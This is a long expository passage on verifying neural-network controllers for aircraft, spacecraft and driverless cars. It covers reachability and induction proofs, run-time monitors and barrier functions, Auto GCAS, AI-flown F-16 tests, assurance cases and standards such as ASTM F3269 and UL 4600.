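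Under those conditions, they could show that a drone flown by a network trained to resist small input errors would always be within 2 units of its intended path after 20 seconds, while one flown by an ordinary network might not. Checking the networks on their own gave weaker results. The verifier could prove that the network would pitch the drone down when it was too high only if "too high" meant at least 27 to 46 units above the path, depending on the training. The drone's horizontal position varied by only about 41 units in the training data, so such a guarantee has no practical use. Kessler and colleagues conclude that the special training helped but that its benefits were "limited in scope and usefulness", which they attribute to the limits of the tools and the complexity of the drone's motion.

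### Proofs by induction

Following the boxes for 20 seconds does not prove that the vehicle is safe in the 21st, but induction can prove that it stays safe forever. The simplest form of induction shows that no safe state leads to an unsafe one in a single step, so a vehicle that starts safe stays safe. This proof can fail even when the system is safe, because it has to cover states that the vehicle would never reach. In k-induction, the next state has to be proved safe only when the last k states were all safe, which rules out many of the states that make the simpler proof fail.

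Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, adapted k-induction to a network that docks one small spacecraft with another. They wanted to prove that the spacecraft would eventually arrive, and for that one needs a quantity that cannot keep falling for ever. Distance alone would not do, because the spacecraft sometimes moves away before it turns back. They therefore tried to prove that, from every state within certain limits, there is some number of steps k, at most 20, after which

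distance has fallen by at least ε, or speed has fallen by at least ε

where ε is a small positive number. Speed cannot fall below zero, so it cannot go on falling while the distance never does. Sooner or later the spacecraft must move closer.

The original network had two layers of 256 nodes. Verifying it was slow, and in many regions the verifier found counterexamples for every k tested. In one counterexample, the spacecraft started about 74 centimetres from its target and moved steadily away for many steps before turning round.

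Mandal and colleagues then redesigned the network to make it easier to verify. They cut each layer to 20 nodes, replaced the nodes' smooth curves with the max(0, …) rule that verifiers handle best, and removed some of the inputs. They also changed the reward to encourage a direct approach, and started the training runs within 5 metres of the target instead of 150. They had divided the problem into 71 regions, and this time the proof succeeded in all of them, with k never above 12. Each region's proof took about three minutes on average and 72 minutes at most. The new network also flew a more direct route, so in this case making the controller easier to verify improved its behaviour too, though on an easier task.

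The proof shows that the spacecraft will at some point move closer, but still not that it docks, because it might drift away again. Ruling that out would also require a proof that the spacecraft keeps getting closer once it starts to approach, which Mandal and colleagues left for later work. They had tried reachability analysis on the same problem without success. However finely they divided the space, they kept finding loops of cells and could not rule out that the spacecraft would circle them forever.

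They report more complete results from a different method, which trains a second network, V, alongside the controller. V gives every state a number, and the verifier has to confirm that

- V is at most β in every starting state and at least α, a larger number, in every unsafe state
- V is never below γ
- from any undocked state where V is at most β, V falls by at least ε at each step.

If all these conditions hold, V can never climb from β to α, so the spacecraft never becomes unsafe. It must also dock within about (β − γ)/ε steps, because otherwise V would fall below γ. When the verifier finds a counterexample, the researchers add it to the training data and train again. The researchers used this method to prove both safety and arrival for the docking problem, but training is not guaranteed to produce a suitable V. Run-time monitors can use a related function, called a barrier function,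 to decide when to override a controller.

### What a proof leaves open

Even a correct proof covers only the property someone wrote down. A network could satisfy every property in the Reluplex table and still cause a collision, because a property that forbids advising "carry on" doesn't ensure that the network advises the right turn. Networks seldom have a complete specification, so Clavière and colleagues check the whole closed loop instead, but someone must still define failure. For two aircraft, 500 feet of separation is a natural limit. Kessler and colleagues had no obvious danger zone for their drone, so they defined failure by its distance from a line, although a drone could follow the line perfectly and still hit another drone on it.

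The proof also assumes that the vehicle moves as its equations describe. In Clavière and colleagues' model, both aircraft fly at the same altitude, at constant speeds of 700 and 600 feet per second. The drone reaches its new rate of turn instantly. The other aircraft never turns, so the 90.3% does not cover encounters in which the other pilot turns. The modeled controller also receives the true distance and heading, so an error in the radar or tracking software could put a real aircraft outside the proof. Engineers can widen the assumptions to allow for turns and sensor errors, but the boxes then grow faster and the proved share is likely to shrink.

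When a controller uses a camera, it is hard to specify which inputs the proof should cover. An 8-by-16-pixel greyscale image with 256 shades per pixel has about 10^308 possible values, nearly all of them meaningless noise, and nobody can write down a formula that picks out the ones showing a taxiway. Local robustness proofs avoid this problem by covering only small changes to a known image, so a proof for a dry taxiway at noon does not cover a wet one at dusk.

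ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues used another approach to this problem, developed by earlier researchers. A second network takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings, and generates the image the camera might capture. Joining this generator to the controller makes one network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, and a verifier can cover the ranges of all four. The proof applies to every image the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to produce skid marks or puddles, the proof doesn't cover them, and no one has an established way to check that a generator covers everything a real camera will capture.

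The network in the proof also differs from the one on board, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while a computer rounds every result. This matters most when two pieces of advice have nearly equal scores. Near 0.5, neighbouring numbers in the common 32-bit format are about 0.00000006 apart, so two scores that differ by less than that may come out equal or in the wrong order. Reluplex also rounds its numbers, for speed. It periodically checks that the accumulated error is small, but its developers acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

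The contest's organizers ran into the same difficulty. Earlier rules allowed a small tolerance, so two tools might both count as right when one proved a property and the other "disproved" it with an input that violated it only within the tolerance. Since 2026, a counterexample refutes another tool's proof only if it violates the property with no tolerance when the organizers run the network on a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues concede that this run also rounds its numbers. This is probably the easiest of the four gaps to close, because some tools already allow for rounding, and a developer can prove a slightly stricter property, with a margin larger than any rounding error.

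### From proofs to probabilities

A proof can remove a whole class of failures and still give no failure rate, because it doesn't consider how often each situation occurs. At best, it gives a limit:

chance of failure ≤ share of encounters that the proof does not cover

Encounters that break the proof's assumptions count as uncovered. If every real encounter fitted Clavière and colleagues' model, and encounters were spread evenly over the model's starting states, the upper limit on the chance of collision would be 9.7% per encounter. Neither condition holds, so even this weak limit is only an illustration.

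A proof can, however, reduce the testing that remains. Showing that a controller fails at most once in a million encounters would normally take 3 million encounters without a failure. If a proof actually covers 90.3% of encounters, testers need to sample only the other 9.7%. The controller can fail in up to one in 97,000 of those without exceeding the overall limit, and showing that it stays within that rate takes about 291,000 encounters without a failure, roughly a tenth as many. The same reduction applied to the 3 billion flight hours needed for a catastrophic failure would leave about 300 million, which is still too many to fly, so for aircraft the proof would have to cover nearly everything.

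Probabilistic verification includes the likelihood of events in the proof. Ordinary reachability analysis treats a one-in-a-billion sequence of gusts and pilot errors the same as a common one. Once the analysis allows the aircraft a realistic range of movements, it nearly always classifies the system as unsafe because some unlucky sequence ends in a collision. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) instead calculates an upper limit on the probability of a near mid-air collision. It uses a research system, loosely modelled on ACAS X, that advises pilots to climb or descend. Each of the system's networks has five layers of 25 nodes.

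They divided the possible encounters into cells and used a verifier to find every piece of advice that the network could give anywhere in each cell. Cells where the aircraft are already too close get a probability of 1. The calculation then works backwards, one second at a time, and assumes the worst wherever a cell leaves room for doubt. Suppose that, after a given piece of advice, the aircraft has a 50%, 30% or 20% chance of three different accelerations. If the most dangerous cells that these can lead to have collision probabilities of at most 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10, the limit for that advice is

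0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.031

If the network might give other advice somewhere in the same cell, the cell gets the highest of the limits.

This method gives a useful limit only if the cells are small enough. In a simplified version of the problem with 340,000 cells, the upper limit on the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1, which guarantees nothing. Splitting the cells where it mattered most, until there were 12 million, lowered the limit to 0.027. For the full problem, after ten days of computing, Sydney Katz and colleagues could guarantee that the probability was below 0.0605 for any encounter that began 40 seconds before the aircraft came close horizontally. The method also revealed a programming error in how they had produced the networks.

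A guarantee of 6% is far weaker than aviation requires. If an aircraft had such an encounter every 1,000 hours, the rate invented earlier for simulated encounters, the upper bound would be 6 × 10^-5 near mid-air collisions per flight hour. Even if only a tenth of those were real collisions, that would be 6,000 times the 10^-9 limit for a catastrophic failure. The system may be far safer than this, because the 6% applies to the worst starting position, with both aircraft descending fast, and the calculation assumes the worst wherever it is uncertain. More computing would probably lower the figure somewhat.

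The probabilities used in the verification, like a simulator's frequencies, can be checked only against records of real flights, not by more computing. Sydney Katz and colleagues assumed that, after most kinds of advice, the aircraft has a 20% chance each second of accelerating the wrong way, and that the other aircraft is equally likely to accelerate up, accelerate down or do neither. They chose these values to be cautious.

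## Monitors that override the network in flight

Engineers can also leave the network unproved and prove something simpler. In run-time assurance, a monitor checks each of the network's commands before it reaches the aircraft's controls, and a backup controller replaces or changes any unsafe ones.

The proof covers the monitor, the backup and the aircraft's motion, and treats the network as a black box that might command anything. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a more complex network therefore doesn't make the proof harder, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they retrain the network.

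### Stopping before a boundary

A monitor has to keep the vehicle in the safe set, the states from which it can still stay within its limits forever. Checking that the vehicle is within its limits now isn't enough. A car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 mph hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time.

Suppose a drone is flying at 20 metres per second straight towards the edge of its permitted airspace, and can speed up or brake at up to 4 metres per second squared. Stopping from speed v takes v^2/8 metres, which is 50 metres here. If d is the distance to the edge, the drone is in the safe set as long as

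h = 8d − v^2 ≥ 0

When h is zero, full braking stops the drone exactly at the edge. When h is negative, it is too late.

In the switching form, called the Simplex architecture, the monitor predicts where the network's command would put the drone a moment later. If h would still be zero or more, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise the backup controller takes over and brakes as hard as it can. Say the drone is 52 metres from the edge and the network commands full acceleration. A tenth of a second later, the drone would be 49.98 metres from the edge but need 52.02 metres to stop, so the monitor rejects the command. With full braking, it would be 50.02 metres from the edge and need 48.02 metres to stop.

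The proof is a short induction. Every command that the monitor accepts keeps the drone in the safe set, and so does full braking from anywhere in the set. A drone that starts in the safe set therefore stays in it, whatever commands the network outputs.

Switching can be rough. The brakes come on at full strength, and near the edge control may flick back and forth between network and backup, which wears out the actuators. The filtering form avoids this by changing the command only as much as necessary. At each step it solves a small optimisation problem:

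minimise (u − u_network)^2

subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here u is the acceleration sent to the drone, within its physical limits, and u_network is the one the network commanded. For an aircraft with several controls, the filter minimises the sum of the squared differences. The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h. Engineers call h a barrier function and the inequality a barrier constraint.

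The constraint limits how fast the safety margin h may shrink. When h is large, α(h) is also large and the network can do almost anything. As h gets smaller, the margin must shrink more slowly. At h = 0 it may not shrink at all, so the drone can reach the edge of the safe set but not cross it.

This works only if some available command always satisfies the constraint. For the drone, dh/dt = −2v(4 + u), which is zero under full braking (u = −4), so full braking always satisfies it. If α(h) is h per second, the constraint becomes u ≤ −4 + h/(2v). The table compares the two forms when the drone flies at 20 metres per second and the network commands full acceleration.

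| Distance to the edge | Switching monitor | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | Accelerate at 4 m/s² | Accelerate at 4 m/s² |
| 75 m | Accelerate at 4 m/s² | Accelerate at 1 m/s² |
| 60 m | Accelerate at 4 m/s² | Brake at 2 m/s² |
| 50 m | Brake at 4 m/s² | Brake at 4 m/s² |

The filter acts earlier and more gently. A steeper α would make it act later and more abruptly.

Both forms depend on the equations of motion. If the brakes deliver only 3.6 metres per second squared, a drone that starts braking at 50 metres crosses the edge at 6.3 metres per second. Engineers can require the constraint to hold for every gust or weak brake within a stated range, but this makes the safe set smaller.

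### Finding the safe set of a real aircraft

The drone's safe set can be written in one line, but the safe set for a vehicle with many variables can be too hard to calculate in advance. In that case, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre during the flight. It accepts a command if the manoeuvre, simulated from the state the command would produce, stays within the limits and ends in something the aircraft can keep doing, such as hovering or flying a safe circle. The simulation becomes less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

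This arrangement means nobody has to prove the backup controller correct. If the controller fails to find a new safe path, the aircraft follows the last one the monitor checked. Hobbs and colleagues point out that even a neural network could propose the paths.

Engineers can also train a network as the barrier function, but then they have to verify that network. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes how to check it in flight, only for the states that the vehicle could reach in the next moments. With 100 grid points along each of four variables, a full check covers 100 million points, while a check along a single path covers about 100.

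The monitor must check far enough ahead, and quickly enough, for the vehicle to stop in time. If it takes a reading every 0.1 seconds and the vehicle needs 2 seconds to stop, each check must cover the next 2.2 seconds and finish in under 0.1 seconds. Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on a simulated satellite rendezvous, where it added little computing time. The method warns before the vehicle enters a region where the barrier function is invalid, but another system must then make the vehicle safe.

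### How the reliability sum changes

Suppose the network gives an unsafe command once in 10,000 flight hours, and the monitor misses one in 100,000 of those commands. If the backup always works when called on, the rate of unsafe commands that reach the aircraft is

10^-4 per hour × 10^-5 = 10^-9 per hour

This meets the usual limit for a catastrophic failure condition, even if every such command causes a catastrophe. The calculation is attractive because neither number looks impossible to demonstrate on its own.

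The network's error rate is the easier one to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that it is no higher than one unsafe command in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 flight hours without one. Ten test aircraft that each fly 1,000 hours a year would need three years. Testers can also tolerate some unsafe commands, since the monitor or a safety pilot should stop them from becoming accidents. The test flights still have to resemble later service.

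The monitor's miss rate is a bigger problem, because showing that it is no higher than one in 100,000 takes 300,000 unsafe commands without a miss. If testers waited for the network to produce these commands at a rate of one every 10,000 hours, they would need 3 billion flight hours, as many as without a monitor. The monitor reduces the flight testing needed only if the evidence that it works comes from somewhere else, such as a proof or many unsafe commands that testers create on purpose. In the wingman test that Hobbs and colleagues planned, a scripted controller would replace the network on some flights to test the monitor.

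Scripted mistakes may not be the ones that the network makes, and the product needs the miss rate for the network's own mistakes. Suppose one unsafe command in 100 happens because a faulty sensor gives both network and monitor the wrong position, and the monitor misses half of these. Even if it catches all the others, the result is

10^-4 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5 × 10^-7 per hour

which is 500 times the limit. To stay within it, shared faults of this kind could cause no more than one unsafe command in 50,000.

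If the monitor's misses cluster where the network errs, a calculation that treats the two as independent will be wrong, just as shared mistakes undermined the assumption of independence in Knight and Leveson's experiment with redundant programs. Like Littlewood's simple backup, a monitor is more likely to fail independently of the network than a second network would be, and it learns nothing from the training data. But even a monitor that has been proved correct needs correct inputs, so evidence of independence has to include a search for every sensor, data link and power supply that the network and monitor share, and tests of what happens when each one fails.

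A complete proof of the monitor would make the network's error rate almost irrelevant, because an unsafe command could get through only if one of the proof's assumptions failed. If engineers instead multiply the network's error rate by the monitor's miss rate, they have to measure the error rate again each time they retrain the network and check whether its new mistakes are ones the monitor tends to miss.

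### The hazard analysis of a neural network wingman

The Air Force Research Laboratory looked for such shared faults on paper in Hobbs and colleagues' analysis of the wingman test, which they called "Have Leash". The network would have three safeguards:

- A filter would change any command that would bring the wingman too close to the lead aircraft or take it out of the test area.
- An envelope protection monitor would hand control to the safety pilot if quantities such as speed or angle of attack went outside set limits.
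- The safety pilot could take over at any time.

The researchers began with five kinds of loss, from a death to a wasted mission, and six hazards that could lead to them. For each signal that passes between parts of the system, they then considered what would happen if it were wrong, missing, too early or too late, or if it lasted too long or not long enough. They also listed 14 "common cause scenarios", including jet wash, a distracted pilot and a loss of GPS. Losing GPS could contribute to three of the six hazards: flying too close to another aircraft, leaving the permitted airspace, and failing to carry out the planned test.

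Their diagram of the system shows the same position reports going to the network, the filter, the envelope monitor and the pilot, so a plausible but wrong position could mislead all the software at once. The pilot can also look out of the window, since the flights are planned for daylight and clear weather. The network's training favours staying at or below the lead's altitude when close, so that the pilot can see the lead aircraft. An uncrewed wingman would lack this independent check.

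The researchers required both aircraft to check that the lead's reported values are reasonable. If the filter fails, it must send an error signal that automatically gives the pilot control. They found that someone must check the starting position before switching the network on, because the filter can't help if the wingman is already too close to the lead or to the edge of the test area. The analysis produced requirements but no failure rate, and the researchers left the acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms for the design stage.

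### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a well-documented monitor already in service, protects aircraft from human mistakes by taking control of a fighter that is about to fly into the ground. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, stress that it contains no neural network. It is conventional software, and the black box it monitors is the pilot.

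On the F-16, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) keeps predicting the path of a single recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull-up. If that path comes too close to the terrain on its digital map, the system flies the manoeuvre. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9g, and the jet dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

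Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that US Air Force F-16s flew into terrain 34 times between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014, and by 2023 the system was credited with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft.

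Those saves are good evidence that a simple monitor can rescue an aircraft from a controller nobody can predict, but much weaker evidence of how often the monitor misses an emergency. Even if the system had never missed one, 12 successes in 12 emergencies would only show, at 95% confidence, that its miss rate is below 22%.

The development tests give a tighter limit. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, which puts the chance of failure below about 0.18%. That is still 180 times the one in 100,000 in the example above. With a network that errs once in 10,000 hours, the combined failure rate would be below about 1.8 × 10^-7 per hour, but only if the network's mistakes were no harder to handle than the test dives.

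### Neural networks and AI agents in the air

NASA flew neural networks on a modified F-15 in its Intelligent Flight Control System project in the 2000s. The networks adjusted the conventional flight controls to keep the aircraft manageable after damage, which engineers simulated in flight by, for example, locking a control surface. In later flights, the networks continued learning in the air. Hours flown with such a controller are hard to add up because the network changes slightly during each flight. The pilot could switch back to the conventional controls.

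More recent flights have used the X-62A, the US Air Force Test Pilot School's modified F-16 and one of the two aircraft considered for Have Leash. Its computers keep experimental controllers within part of the aircraft's normal range of flight, so the safety pilot has room to recover. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2026), says that earlier flights proved an AI agent could fly the jet in a dogfight. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that the aircraft carried the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, at more than 550 mph in May 2024 as it chased a crewed jet.

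The latest results come from April 2026, though the Air Force announced them only in August. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that AI agents flew 27 intercepts of other aircraft in eight flights, finding their targets with live data from an infrared sensor. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) identifies the target aircraft as a T-38 jet trainer. If all 27 intercepts went well, the chance of failure is below about one in ten per intercept. These flights can show that an agent copes with real sensor data, but not that it does so reliably.

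In July 2026 DARPA announced that an AI agent was also flying an ordinary F-16, fitted with a conversion kit that leaves the jet's core software unchanged. A pilot stays on board and can switch between human and AI control. With several such aircraft, testers could collect flight hours faster and better estimate how often an agent gives an unsafe command. DARPA did not state in the announcement how often the pilot has had to take over.

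### The ASTM standard

The main standard for these monitors is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the unmanned aircraft committee of ASTM, a standards organization. It describes how a developer can use run-time assurance for a complex function that has not gone through the usual design and checking process, called design-time assurance in the standard.

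ASTM approved the first edition in 2017 and the current one, F3269-21, in July 2021. The first edition used the Simplex design, with its hard switch to a backup. Hobbs and colleagues say the revision also allows for filters.

### Objections and replies

One objection to monitors is that they often rely on the same sensors as the network, as Have Leash illustrates. The usual remedies are to give the monitor its own sensors and to make it check its data, for instance by rejecting impossible values or detecting when a component stops sending signals. Auto GCAS won't start a recovery if a system it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. This leaves the pilot unprotected until the fault clears.

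A monitor can most easily get information separate from the network's when the hazard is on a map. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* explains that Auto GCAS uses GPS and a terrain database, so it doesn't have to recognize a mountain in a camera image. Similarly, a monitor with an accurate GPS position could catch a camera-guided aircraft drifting off a taxiway. But a map doesn't show a truck crossing that taxiway, so the monitor would need its own way to detect the truck. That is much the same perception problem the network has, and fog could impair both.

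Some tasks also lack a safe fallback. A car can usually stop, a helicopter can hover, and an airplane can circle until its fuel runs low. But stopping in a freeway lane can cause a crash, and an airplane about to land has to fly close to the ground. Auto GCAS does not intervene during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for its recovery manoeuvre. A network that landed an aircraft would need a different monitor for landing, with its own definition of safe.

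When an aircraft faces two dangers at once, the usual escape from one can lead into the other. Climbing away from the ground, for example, may cause a collision with another aircraft. Monitors can be combined to prevent this, and the Air Force has developed a system that rejects any maneuver to avoid another aircraft if it would fly into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such integration greatly increases cost and development time. Separate monitors are easier to verify, but something must then rank the dangers. For example, the aircraft may have to leave its permitted airspace to avoid the ground.

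Needless interventions are a further risk, because a sudden manoeuvre can injure a pilot or damage the aircraft. They add a second term to the reliability sum:

catastrophes per hour = unsafe commands per hour × chance of a miss + needless interventions per hour × chance that one causes a catastrophe

Suppose the monitor intervenes needlessly once in 1,000 hours, and one in 100,000 of these interventions ends in a crash. The second term is then 10^-8 per hour, ten times the limit, and the monitor causes most of the remaining risk. Making it more sensitive would reduce misses but add needless interventions.

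For this reason, the designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid the ground, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery they think is wrong, which nobody on board a pilotless aircraft could do.

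## Assurance cases and certification rules

A monitor, a proof, a simulator and a few hundred test flights each cover part of the risk of a learned controller, so someone has to argue that together they make the aircraft or car safe enough. An assurance case is that argument in writing, with its evidence, for one system in one stated use. It is called a safety case when it deals only with safety. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, following the Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people. Developers of driverless cars have since adopted them too.

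### How the argument fits together

An assurance case starts with a claim about the whole system, such as "this car can carry passengers in Phoenix without unreasonable risk". That claim is too broad to test, so the developers split it into sub-claims, and split those again, until each is narrow enough for a proof, a test or a set of records to support it directly. At every split they must also explain why the sub-claims together are enough to establish the claim above them.

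In an assurance case for a network that advises a pilot how to avoid other aircraft, the top claim might be that the network's advice causes a collision no more than once in a billion flight hours. This figure is invented for illustration.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A close encounter happens at most once in 1,000 flight hours | Records: radar tracks of real traffic |
| In 90% of encounters, no advice that the network can give leads to a collision | Proof: reachability analysis |
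| In the other 10%, the network gives fatal advice at most once in 1,000 encounters | Simulation: 3,000 such encounters without a failure |
| A monitor misses at most one in 100 pieces of fatal advice | Monitor tests: 300 deliberately bad commands, all caught |
| Real aircraft, sensors and pilots behave as the proof and the simulator assume | Flight tests: a few hundred scripted encounters |

The reasoning that joins the first four rows is a multiplication:

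10^-3 × 0.1 × 10^-3 × 10^-2 = 10^-9 per flight hour

Testing the top claim directly would take 3 billion flight hours, but a modest test programme could support each of these figures. This makes assurance cases attractive, but it also means the multiplication needs careful checking.

Some errors in a proof's assumptions do little harm. Suppose a proof is meant to cover 90% of encounters and assumes that the other aircraft flies straight, but in a tenth of those encounters the other pilot turns. The share of encounters the proof doesn't cover rises from 10% to 19%, and the collision rate nearly doubles.

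The last row is the weakest part of the argument, because every other row depends on it. A navigation fault that gives the network and the monitor the same wrong position would again make the multiplication invalid. If half of the affected encounters ended in a collision, the fault could affect at most one encounter in 500,000 without exceeding the limit. A few hundred scripted encounters are too few to show that the fault is this rare, and showing it from ordinary encounters alone would take 1.5 billion flight hours.

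Engineers could avoid this problem by logging navigation errors on every flight, since the equipment runs whether or not another aircraft is near. They would then need a further sub-claim that errors are no more common near other aircraft, which would be false if GPS were jammed over a busy region.

The assumption about pilots can also be wrong. MCAS was software on the 737 MAX that could push the nose down. In its safety assessment, Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as a major failure rather than a catastrophic one, because it assumed that pilots would quickly counter it. The software did what its requirements specified in the 2018 and 2019 crashes, which killed 346 people.

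### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how Waymo decides on a release. Before the cars drive in a new place or under new conditions, reviewers examine the results of all the company's safety work and decide whether any unreasonable risk remains. The evidence comes from the three basic types of testing listed in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020): simulation, closed courses and public roads. Waymo then monitors the cars on the road to see whether they perform as well as the approval assumed. It treats its crash data only as a later check.

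Francesca Favarò and colleagues at Waymo described the safety case in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) and the criteria for approving new software in a second paper in 2025. The criteria include:

- hazards from the vehicle's design, and cybersecurity
- how well the car avoids collisions in staged and simulated conflicts
- the predicted rate of collisions, by severity
- behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists
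- obedience to traffic rules, and how often the car gets stuck
- how the company finds and handles problems in the field.

Some of these apply to averages over many miles and others to single events, so one bad simulated collision can raise concern about a release even if its predicted injury rate is low.

For collision avoidance, Waymo compares the car with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict. No real driver is always that attentive, so this is a harder standard than the average human in the crash comparison. In simulations of fatal crashes from Arizona, the model replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model prevented 62.5% of the collisions, and Waymo's software prevented 75%.

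Waymo has published the kinds of criteria it uses but not the thresholds for meeting them, so an outsider can't tell how strict they are. The results offer some indirect evidence of this. Waymo used the process to approve its surface-street driving, which has a good crash record, but also its freeway service, which it has since stopped. The freeway incidents included cars driving into construction zones, which are a common hazard.

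### UL 4600

The main standard for safety cases of this kind is UL 4600, from the American standards organization UL. The first edition came out in 2020, and its principal author was Philip Koopman, whose objections to the RAND calculation appeared earlier. The developer must write a safety case that addresses long lists of topics, from sensor faults to maintenance and the behaviour of people near the car, or gives a reason for leaving a topic out. An assessor independent of the developers then checks the case. The standard does not require a driving test or a set number of miles.

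UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that would reveal a false claim before anyone gets hurt. Suppose the safety case includes the claim that the car detects a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van in time to stop. The developer could count late detections per 1,000 miles. If the count is higher than the rate assumed in the safety case, the claim is wrong, even if no pedestrian has been hit. Late detections are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can collect useful evidence in weeks, although the count doesn't give the death rate.

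The standard is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it. Two companies could both comply and still have quite different levels of risk, because each chooses its own top claim and has to persuade only its assessor.

### The case against safety cases

Nancy Leveson, who helped run the experiment on redundant programs, argued in 2011 that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. She recommended that engineers instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

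The Nimrod disaster is the usual example. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently compiled a safety case for the type. In his official 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave judged that this work had been the best chance to catch design flaws that had been in the aircraft for decades. But the people involved generally assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. When BAE Systems handed the work over, about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified.

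The Nimrod's clean record did not prove that the aircraft was safe, and it made people less careful with the analysis that should have provided the missing evidence. An excellent crash record could have the same effect on the developers of a fleet of driverless cars.

Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them short, easy to understand, and produced by the organization that has to live with the risk. These changes would help reduce padding and box-ticking but would do less about bias, because a short case can be as one-sided as a long one.

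Another objection is that nobody knows how to calculate how much confidence a finished case deserves. A reviewer may be fairly sure of a proof, less sure of a simulator and unsure whether the list of hazards is complete, and there is no agreed way to combine these judgements. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed methods in 2017 and found that they could give implausible answers. The methods' inventors had mostly supported them with worked examples rather than evidence that the calculated confidence matched how systems performed in practice.

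### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby responded to these criticisms with *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a stricter way of building an assurance case. It limits the argument to a few standard kinds of step, each with its own conditions. For example, anyone who splits a claim into parts has to justify that the parts cover the whole claim.

They also have to record doubts, which Bloomfield and Rushby call defeaters. For the collision-avoidance network, one defeater is "the monitor and the network use the same GPS receiver". Somebody must show that it is unfounded, change the system or the argument, or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The case is finished when no known doubt could credibly overturn the decision. Recording defeaters makes the search for trouble, which Leveson wanted, a formal part of the document, though it can't account for doubts that nobody thought of.

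Evidence has to distinguish a true claim from a false one. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss is

log [P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)]

A record of 300 certification flight hours without a catastrophe is only about 1.00003 times as likely if the true catastrophe rate is 10^-9 per hour as it is if the rate is 10^-7. The logarithm of that ratio is almost zero, so by this measure too the flights provide practically no support for the 10^-9 claim.

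For the confidence in a whole case, one cautious rule is to add up the doubts. If the top claim follows from its sub-claims, then

doubt in the top claim ≤ sum of the doubts in the sub-claims

If a top claim rests on five sub-claims, each 95% certain, it is at least 75% certain. Raising each sub-claim to 99% raises that minimum to 95%. The rule adds up the doubts without assuming they are independent, but the minimum falls quickly as sub-claims are added. Real cases can have hundreds. With 100 sub-claims, each 99% certain, the minimum is zero. Even if all the doubts were independent, confidence in the top claim would be only 37%.

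Bloomfield and Rushby use such numbers to supplement the logical argument and to show where more evidence would help most. The numbers don't seem able to support much more than that. This leaves a gap, because conservative Bayesian inference needs a starting belief, such as 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, and that figure would have to come from the safety case.

### A proposal to certify by sampling

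Some researchers would prefer to replace the assurance case's argument with a measurement. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority first choose an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a range of conditions. The developer would then sample the network's behaviour in that range and receive a certificate if an upper limit on its failure rate, calculated from those samples, is no higher than δ.

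Their example is a network that detects pedestrians for automatic emergency braking, with δ set at 10^-9 per operating hour. The sampling works like this:

1. Draw a set of images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Alter each one many times at random, within stated limits, to imitate glare, a scratched lens or sensor noise.
3. For each altered image, record the highest score that the network gives to a wrong answer.
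4. Check that these scores follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation. Use the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would win.
5. Average the estimates over all the images and add a margin for sampling error.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives

n = ln(1/α) / (2t^2)

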